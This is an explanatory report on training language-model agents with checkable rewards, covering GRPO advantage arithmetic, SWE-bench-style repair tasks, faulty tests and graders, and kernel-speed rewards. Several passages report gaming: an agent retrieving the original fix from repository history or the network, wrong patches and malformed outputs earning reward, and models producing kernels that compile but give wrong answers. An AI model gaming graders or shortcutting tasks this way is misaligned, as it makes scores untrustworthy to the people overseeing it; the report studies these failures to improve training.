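# Checkable machine learning engineering tasks as a route from coding reinforcement learning to faster AI research

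## How training on measured outcomes works, and what AI research consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-based training, the score comes from a measured result rather than a person's opinion of the work. For example, a program might run a language model's code against a set of tests, or compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a leading way to improve language models on mathematics and code after their initial training on text.

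AI research consists largely of writing and running programs, and many of those programs produce a result that researchers want to improve, such as whether tests pass, how many milliseconds a calculation takes, or a model's loss (its average prediction error). Training models to improve such results might therefore make them better at building their successors. AI companies already use models for this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was by mid-August running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. How much of this comes from training on checkable tasks, and how far it can go, depends on how the training works and what researchers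 do.

### From an attempt to a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of time.

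Suppose a data loader, the part of a training program that feeds examples to the model, silently drops the last batch of every file, and an agent's task is to fix it. The agent starts on an isolated computer with a copy of the code. It reads files, makes an edit, runs the program, finds that the edit broke something else, and submits a version after about forty steps. This sequence is one rollout. A grader runs twenty tests on the submitted code and returns a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Engineers package the task, the computer and the grader as a training environment so that thousands of rollouts can run without anyone watching.

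The model can learn from a test that checks its repairs, without being shown a correct one. Training by imitation needs a worked solution for each task, and those take a lot of work to write for hard engineering problems.

### One update, with numbers

Training uses the reward to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. For each token in a rollout, policy-gradient methods compute which small change to the weights would make that token more likely, then make that change in proportion to how much better the rollout did than expected. The reward must be compared with what was expected because on an easy task even a careless attempt earns it.

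The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed that network. Its method, group relative policy optimisation, runs the model several times on the same task and uses the group's own average as the expectation. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) called it the workhorse of training on verifiable rewards, and *SVoT* (2026) applied the same formula to spatial reasoning. For rollout *i* with reward *r*, the advantage is

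$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group.

If two of eight attempts at the data-loader repair pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (These values use the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages of the two successes add up to the same size as those of the six failures, with the opposite sign. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, so if only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65.

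Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. For each token the method computes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the probability of the token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. It averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group. The update maximises that average, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which many implementations leave out. The clipping works as a brake. With ε at 0.2, for instance, the objective stops rewarding any further increase once a token from a successful attempt has become 1.2 times as likely as it was.

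All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the method assigns credit crudely. If a successful repair included ten minutes of pointless file-reading, training makes that reading more likely too. This effect averages out only over many groups, because the useless behaviour appears in failures as often as in successes.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) noted that this happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard. A model with a 25% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all eight about 10% of the time, while a model with a 1% chance fails all eight about 92% of the time. Raising the group size to 64, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used, lowers the 92% figure to roughly 53% but requires eight times as many attempts.

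*DeepSeekMath* trained a model with seven billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition-level MATH set. The rewards came from another neural network trained to judge solutions. A test suite or a timer can replace that network without changing the formula.

The method reinforces only attempts that the model has already produced, so researchers dispute whether it adds ability or only helps the model choose better among things it could already do. When experimenters let the original model try as many times as the trained one, the gap between them often shrinks or vanishes, which suggests that training improved the model's choices. But researchers have also reported that some long training runs produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model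 did not. Tu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on both sides and found that the answer depends heavily on how well the original model already covered the subject and on whether the comparison gave both models the same number of tries.

The dispute matters less for engineering work than it may seem, because an agent that repairs the loader on the first try is more useful than one that needs eight tries, even if both can eventually repair it. The difference is greatest when no grader is available at the time of use, since nobody can then easily pick the one good attempt out of eight.

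### What makes a task trainable

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known account of which tasks suit this kind of training. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone else's code for errors is slow, but once somebody has written thorough tests, each new solution takes seconds to judge.

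From this Wei drew a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just marked pass or fail.

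This claim is too strong as a law. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, which are nearly all easy to verify. But people build benchmarks to be easy to verify, so they give little information about tasks that are hard to verify. The claim also uses "proportional" without a unit of measurement. The mechanism he offered is sounder. Accurate checks that need few resources allow many updates, each with a lot of information in it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached much the same view from practice. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that an environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable so that a model can practise in it.

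The group-relative formula shows why several of these conditions bite.

The speed of each check matters because training requires so many of them. One pass through 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each, produces 9.2 million attempts to check. At one second per check, a single machine would need about 107 days, and a few hundred machines would need hours. At one hour per check, the same pass would take more than a thousand machine-years.

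Graded scores provide a training signal in some groups where pass/fail scores would give none. If all eight repairs fail, but one passes eighteen of the twenty tests and another only three, a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed still differs between them. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. Two programs that a timer records as 1% faster than the other six get the same +1.73 as two that run ten times faster, so random variation in the timer can affect training as much as a real speedup.

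A grader must also be hard to fool, which is a stricter requirement than being accurate on ordinary work. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including grader gaming, which means raising the score without doing the task. Wei gave the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can check quickly. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether the site would withstand an attack or a sudden surge of users, so training on the layperson's verdict would not reward getting those things right.

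The last condition, which is missing from Wei's list, is that the model must sometimes succeed, or at least fail by varying amounts. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) made this point about hard reasoning problems, where a group of rollouts provides little training signal because most earn zero. A perfectly checkable task can therefore be too hard to help train current models but become useful as models improve.

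### The stages of AI research

Suppose a team wonders whether changing the order of the training data would produce a better language model. The work has seven stages, and a program can score some of them much better than others.

| Stage | In the example | Natural grader |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decide that data order deserves a month of effort | None that reports quickly |
| Design an experiment | Pick model sizes, comparison runs and repeats | Weak: a program can check the cost, but not whether the result would settle the question |
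| Implement | Write the code that reorders the data | Strong: tests, reference outputs, speed |
| Run | Keep the job going on dozens of chips | Strong: completion, throughput, error logs |
| Measure | Compute the loss on text the model has not seen | Strong for the calculation, weak for the choice of measure |
| Interpret | Work out why the loss fell by half a percent | Weak: statistics can help rule out chance, but not a wrong explanation |
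| Decide what to scale | Use the new order in the next large model | Late: the large run gives a number, after months and at great expense |

Strong graders exist mostly for the middle stages of research, where the work is research engineering, meaning implementing, running, debugging and optimising experiments. The earliest and last stages depend more on research judgement, which can't be scored quickly. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

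The division is less clean than a table suggests. An environment can set a larger goal, such as the lowest possible loss after a day of computing, and let the agent decide which experiments to run. The grader scores only the final loss, but an agent that designs informative experiments and interprets the results correctly will reach a lower one. The score therefore rewards design and interpretation indirectly and on a small scale, though it does not measure whether the goal was worth pursuing.

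Researchers' current use of agents roughly follows the pattern. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute, which divides AI development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, technical help and monitoring of runs notably so, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set the priorities and decided which systems to scale. The shares are of text that agents produced, and a plan takes fewer words than a program, so the small share for planning is weak evidence about how well agents plan.

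A good grader does not guarantee a good agent either, because a task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code is about as measurable as engineering gets, since its output should match a reference and arrive fast.

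Much of the evidence on agents' progress uses another measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes on tasks that people have timed.

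According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind the standard time-horizon figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. A rising time horizon on these tasks is therefore evidence about the middle of the table, but only indirect evidence about its ends.

### The argument as a chain

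The case that training on checkable engineering leads to faster AI research rests on six claims.

1. Research engineering is checkable. Programs can score most of it quickly, cheaply and without being easy to fool.
2. Training on it works. Models that practise on such scores get better at new tasks of the same kind.
3. Coding skill transfers to it. A model that learned to fix ordinary software also becomes better at machine learning experiments.
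4. The gains are real. Higher scores reflect better engineering, and not grader gaming or a flattering comparison.
5. The gains speed up research. Faster engineering leads to faster progress, even though people still make the judgements and computing power stays scarce.
6. No other capability gains more from outcome-based training than AI research does.

Direct training on research engineering and transfer from ordinary coding can partly substitute for each other. A laboratory that finds strong transfer has less need to build expensive machine learning environments, and one with good environments can manage with weak transfer. The gains must also be real, and better engineering must lead to research progress; neither requirement has a substitute. The comparison with other capabilities could fail even if all of this holds. For example, mathematics problems with known answers meet Wei's conditions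 at least as well as training runs do, since checking an answer against a key takes a fraction of a second and no GPU.

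## Passing test suites: training on software tasks

Software repair is a large source of checkable engineering tasks because programmers have already written many of the tests needed to grade them. Open-source projects keep every past version of their code, and a programmer who fixes a bug often adds a test that would have caught it. Each fix that comes with such a test can become a training environment.

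### From a merged change to a training task

In most projects, someone reports a problem in a written issue, and a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the change and merges it into the code. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned these issues and pull requests into tasks, and training collections later used the same format. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) missed the solution x = 0. Turning such a report into a task takes six steps.

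1. Find the merged pull request that fixed the issue, and check that it added or changed tests.
2. Split the change into the fix and the tests.
3. Restore the code to its state just before the change, and install everything it needs in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same on every machine.
4. Run the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the fix as well. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass, and they detect the bug. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass, and they detect damage to the rest of the program.
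5. Give an agent the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
6. Run both sets of tests on the agent's patch, meaning its edits to the code. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The container also has to prevent the agent from finding the answer. A project's stored history may include the original fix, and an agent with a network connection can download it. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left both routes open in 60 trials, and the agent looked up the solution in 19 of them. It solved 65% of the tasks with both routes open, compared with 50% with both closed.

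### Producing tasks in bulk

Every project installs differently, and *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that building a separate environment for each repository quickly takes more resources than anything else. Agents now do much of this work. In *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a language model inspects a repository, tries to install it, reads the errors and revises its script until the tests run. It does this once per repository, and every task from that repository reuses the result.

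The pipeline kept 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from about 580,000 candidates in 21,000 repositories. It discarded a task if no test went from failing to passing, if the results differed across three repeated runs, or if any of three model judges rated the issue as too vague. The team also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue. A model wrote the problem descriptions for these tasks.

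Earlier collections were smaller. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 2,438 tasks for SWE-Gym, one of the first open training collections, and over 8,000 for its successor R2E-Gym. SWE-smith reached 50,000 by breaking working code until some tests fail, and the agent's task is to fix the code. These tasks come from only 128 repositories, about 390 from each, while SWE-rebench V2 gets about nine from each. Inserting bugs therefore saves most of the work of building environments. However, Badertdinov and colleagues point out that artificial bugs may lack the noise and ambiguity of real bug reports.

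Model developers run similar pipelines. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues in nine programming languages. Plenty of raw material remains. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) estimated that about 300 million public pull requests exist, while the first version of SWE-rebench had 21,336 validated tasks. Most of the pull requests would not pass the filters, however.

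### One open training run

*Arctic-SWE* documents a complete training run of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with four billion weights, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Six GPUs ran the model on tasks while the other two updated its weights. The model trained on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests. In each rollout, it had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and it could take up to 100 turns.

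The team updated the model with a variant of group relative policy optimisation. They subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so a success in a group with two passes out of eight gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +1.73. They also replaced the standard clipping with a cap on how much any single token could affect the update.

After 340 updates the model solved 62.0% of the 483 problems the team used from SWE-bench Verified, up from 47.4%. Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for faults. The team later trained on 7,500 more carefully checked tasks from three collections, and repeated that run with a model of nine billion weights. The table also includes scores on the second version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers Go and JavaScript as well as Python.

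| Model and training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 47.4% | 37.9% |
| 4B, R2E-Gym tasks | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| 4B, checked tasks | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| 9B, before training | 56.2% | 48.8% |
| 9B, checked tasks | 65.7% | 70.2% |

The Pro scores are better evidence than the Verified scores, because the team used Verified to choose which saved copy of each model to report. The smaller model learned something more general than Python repairs, since the checked tasks were all in Python but it gained as much on all of Pro (21.8 points) as on its Python part (21.5 points).

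Much of the difficulty came from the training software. The team first tried two public training recipes on 160 easy tasks, and performance with both rose to about 70% and then fell. One fault was that when the model wrote a malformed command, the scaffold returned a hint and let it continue. If the attempt later succeeded, the reward reinforced the malformed command along with everything else. The team fixed this by ending such attempts immediately with a reward of zero.

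Training for longer did not always help either. The software retired each task once all eight attempts at it succeeded, and the smaller model slowly got worse at the retired tasks. Its average reward on a sample of them fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 between updates 350 and 500. This barely affected the training reward, which counted retired tasks as solved. The larger model, trained on the same tasks, did not get worse at the retired ones.

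In *SPROUT*, a different team (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the much larger Qwen3.8-27B on tasks from SWE-rebench V2. Standard group-relative training raised the model's score on the hard part of SWE-bench Pro from 62.7% to 74.5%. But it lowered the model's scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software tasks, from 37.2% to 33.6%, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, from 49.4% to 39.3%.

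The team's own method did better on all three, with 84.3%, 40.7% and 64.0%. It saves the state of the disk after every turn. When attempts fail, the model reads the test results, picks an earlier point that still looks promising and continues from there. This produces some successes on long tasks that would otherwise have produced only failures. Training on test suites works on tasks like the training tasks, but the losses on the other two benchmarks show that even nearby skills do not improve automatically.

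### What the tests get wrong

The SymPy task is flawed because its tests check all three issues that the original pull request fixed, while its description covers only one. An agent that follows the description exactly gets a reward of 0. In another task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI examined 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found faults like these in 59.4% of them.

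Engineers had screened those problems by hand, but training collections rarely get such screening. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym with two families of language models. It counted a test as unfair only if the test rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. By that standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had an unfair test. The figure is approximate because models decided which alternatives were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 suspect test conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed that the issue did not specify what the condition required in 33 of them.

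Wrong patches can also pass the tests. Among the distinct patches that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before, and the audit was inconclusive for another 37.3%. *Arctic-SWE* found the same weakness in other collections, where a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward in 30% of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks.

An unfair test does the most harm when the model sometimes passes it. A test that rejects every reasonable patch gives every attempt the same zero, so the task only wastes computing time. If some attempts pass by luck, training reinforces the lucky guesses. One task from pandas, a Python library for data tables, requires a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test accepts only the original sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. The update therefore favoured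 guessing the sentence over fixing the issue. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the groups that produced any learning signal to unfair tasks of this sort. Developers often drop tasks that their model never solves, but this filter doesn't remove unfair tasks that the model sometimes passes.

To measure how much this matters, the same team trained a nine-billion-weight model on sets of 512 tasks of matched difficulty, three times per set. The model started at 57.2% on held-out Verified problems. Training on the original tasks raised its score to 60.2%, while training on audited tasks, which had cleaner graders, raised it to 62.6%, nearly double the gain. On SWE-bench Pro, the original tasks produced no gain and the audited ones added 2.4 points. These differences are small and come from few runs.

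The evidence is less consistent on tests that accept wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues added stricter tests and saw no detectable change in held-out scores. *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks, and its model reached 59.1% on Verified after 200 updates, compared with at most 55.5% after 350 updates on the same tasks with their old tests. Coverage probably explains much of the difference between the studies. *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests of every task in its comparison, all of which were known to be too lenient, whereas Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered 143 of 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches. However, *Arctic-SWE*'s comparison relies on single runs.

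Developers have started to build such checks into production. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one model judge to detect requirements the description does not justify, and another to detect tests too weak to enforce the requested behaviour.

### Graders that read the work instead of running it

A grader can score a patch by reading it, without running tests. SWE-RL, a method that Meta researchers published in 2025, rewarded patches for textual similarity to the human fix. Many tasks in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lacked a working container, so a large language model judged the repairs. The trained model improved from 41.9% to 44.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a much smaller gain than in the runs with real tests, though the starting models and methods also differed.

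In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied what such a grader needs to be good at. They argued that unit tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. Their grader reads the whole record of an attempt and predicts YES or NO for whether it resolved the issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

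The first test used the grader to choose among finished attempts. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of Verified problems with a single attempt and 62.0% when the grader picked one of 32. The larger Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

In training, they added the grader's score to the test result. An attempt that passed the tests received 1 plus the score, a finished attempt that failed them received the score alone, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. A passing attempt can therefore never rank below a failing one, and eight failed attempts no longer all receive the same reward. With this mixed reward, a model reached 54.8% on Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. Training with the grader alone improved the model faster early on but led to a weaker final result.

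A grader's ability to select the best attempt turned out to be a poor guide to its value in training. Two graders improved best-of-32 selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet one supported steady learning and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. It therefore also matters whether the grader separates good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and whether its scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success. The grader that made training collapse was about three times worse calibrated.

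However, a learned grader is still affected by the faults of tests. Shum and colleagues labelled their grader's training examples with the results of fail-to-pass tests, so it learned from some of the mistakes it was meant to compensate for.

### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

Even an accurate test suite checks only how the code behaves. A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. METR first studied this gap in 2025, using 18 difficult tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. It judged none of the patches that passed the tests ready to merge without changes.

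METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better controlled follow-up. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 Verified tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from three projects, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that human rate.

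After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem, so the gap comes partly from weak tests and partly from standards that tests do not cover. The models were also at a disadvantage because they got one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review.

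The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the study is weak evidence about today's models. Five models are also too few to support the conclusion of the blog Entropic Thoughts that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The blog reanalysed METR's data and found that a flat line predicted the recent merge rates better than a rising one. METR also found that the reasons for rejection had become milder. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than its predecessor and had more patches rejected for code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on code quality.

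According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, the AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers to define what they would merge, and in June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met that standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. This more recent figure is not comparable with METR's because Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty, but it suggests that the gap had not closed by mid-2026.

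How much this matters for AI research depends on how the code will be used. A script for a single experiment has to be correct, but nobody will maintain it. A training framework that hundreds of researchers share for years also needs the qualities that maintainers look for, which a model does not learn from a reward based on tests.

### Where current models stand

The SWE-bench benchmarks have little room left to measure improvement in models. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some of the tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and the company withdrew its earlier advice to use that benchmark. By August, the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) listed Claude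 Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on the original Pro.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. On the 642 that remain, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% and GPT-6-Astra solves 96.9%. The hardest 51 tasks separate the weaker systems more clearly, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%. Part of the rise in scores comes from the repairs, since some tasks had previously rejected every correct answer. The public fixes are also older than the models, so the models may still benefit from having memorized them. Even so, the best systems now routinely complete well-specified code repairs that have fair tests.

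Models have more room to improve on longer tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* names DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as likely successors to SWE-bench. In the *SPROUT* experiments, Kimi K3 scored 72.3% on DeepSWE and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46.9%, with one attempt per task.

### Which laboratory work looks like this

Much of an AI laboratory's daily engineering has the same form as these tasks, and some of it is also divided into pull requests. Epoch AI counted 7,524 merged pull requests between April 2025 and June 2026 in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That is product engineering, but the papers on training and evaluation describe similar work closer to the models.

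Evaluation code is perhaps the closest match. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found a program that misread test reports and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. They also found a test runner that started up to 128 parallel processes on small files and crashed without running anything. Both are ordinary bugs, and a fix can be checked by comparing the program's behavior before and after. Data pipelines are similar, and agents already write parts of them. In SWE-rebench V2, for example, agents write installation scripts, which the pipeline checks by running them.

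Training frameworks have bugs of this kind too. In *Arctic-SWE*, the software that distributed rollouts sent 186 simultaneous requests to one copy of the model and 8 to each of the others. A better scheduler cut the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. A program can check such a fix by counting the requests to each copy and timing the updates.

Other faults in the same framework would have passed any test that existed at the time. Training with one version improved steadily for about 40 passes over the tasks and then collapsed, because a lenient parser had been correcting malformed output, which then earned reward. Once the cause is known, a short test can catch the bug and the repair can become a training task, but finding the cause took a long training run and someone who could interpret its failure.

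## Faster kernels: reward from measured speed

Two versions of the code that does a neural network's arithmetic can return the same numbers while one takes several times as long. Tests that check only correctness reward both versions equally, but a timer can measure the difference. Engineers can therefore train a model on how fast its code runs as well as on whether it works.

### What a kernel does

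A kernel is a small program that carries out one numerical operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU or similar chip. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, but its main memory is slow by comparison, so much of a kernel engineer's work is keeping those units supplied with data. Tiling cuts a large matrix into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Fusion merges several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back.

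Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a large array and then replaces the negative results with zero. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole array, while a fused kernel does both steps in one read and one write. If memory traffic is the bottleneck, the fused kernel takes about half the time.

Training a large model repeats a limited set of operations for weeks on thousands of chips, and the finished model repeats many of them for every token it produces. The speed of the kernels that carry out these operations therefore affects the cost of both training and running the model. Good kernels can also take years to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FlashAttention, an efficient kernel for the central operation of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), appeared five years after the transformer itself.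 After Nvidia released its Hopper chips, engineers needed two years to adapt FlashAttention to them.

### How a grader scores a kernel

Most of this work builds on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each task, the model gets a working program in PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write neural networks, and has to produce a faster program with the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks.

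1. Compile the candidate, and reject it if it does not build or crashes.
2. Generate random inputs, run the reference and the candidate on them, and check that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. KernelBench does this five times.
3. Time both programs over repeated runs and divide the reference's time by the candidate's. The result is the speedup, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.
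4. Count the speedup only if the outputs agreed.

The reference program defines the right answer, so nobody has to write tests, which are the largest source of faults in software-repair tasks. This also makes new tasks easy to produce.

KernelBench reports a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and has a speedup above a threshold *p*:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\big)$$

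The result depends heavily on the baseline. PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode runs each operation separately with a ready-made kernel. torch.compile analyses the whole program first and fuses operations where it can, so it is harder to beat on many tasks. In early 2025 the best models beat even eager mode on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Repeated attempts, with error messages and timings as feedback, raised the share on Level 2 from 36% to 72%, which suggested that models could use a grader's feedback well.

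### Turning speed into a reward

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used one of the simplest rewards for training:

$$S = \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) \times \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

An incorrect kernel scores 0 however fast it runs. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two kernels are wrong (score 0), three are correct but take twice as long as the reference (0.8), two match its speed (1.3), and one runs twice as fast (2.3). The group-relative formula gives these kernels advantages of −1.30, −0.16, +0.55 and +1.98 respectively, so the update favours the fastest kernel most and slightly discourages the slow ones. A pass/fail reward would give −1.73 to the two wrong kernels and +0.58 to each of the others, reinforcing the slowest correct kernel as strongly as the fastest. The speed scores would also still differ once all eight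 attempts were correct, when pass/fail rewards would be identical.

Researchers disagree about how to reward unsuccessful attempts. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's chips, gives a reward of 0.4 for code that compiles and another 1.0 for correct output, because correct kernels are rare early in training. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded compilation, their model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. The right choice probably depends on how often the starting model succeeds and how large the partial credit is.

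A reward directly proportional to speed can overvalue easy gains. Some reference programs are so inefficient that a 50-fold speedup is easy, while a 10% speedup of a well-tuned matrix multiplication would be an achievement. *AMDKernelVault* limits this effect by setting the reward for a speedup of *s* to 0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², up to a maximum of 1.5. Doubling the speed gives a reward of 0.375, and a fourfold speedup reaches the maximum. The cap also limits the damage from a faulty timing.

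Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, went further and replaced the speedup with four reward levels. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile by more than 5%. A model trained this way beat the compiler on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4% for one trained on the raw speedup. A score with several levels is therefore useful, but a finer score is not always better. The size of the effect may be specific to proximal policy optimisation, the method they used, which does not rescale rewards within each task as the group-relative formula does.

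### What training has achieved

Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 180 KernelBench tasks and called the result Kevin. At first the model wrote one kernel per attempt, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 updates. Many kernels were one small fix away from compiling but received no reward, and the model avoided risky optimisations in the correct ones.

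They then let the model write four kernels in sequence, showing it the errors and timings after each. To give credit to an early kernel that fails but leads to a good one, they added later scores to each turn's reward, multiplied by 0.4 for every turn of distance. If three successive kernels score 0, 0.8 and 1.8, the failed first one receives 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8, or about 0.61.

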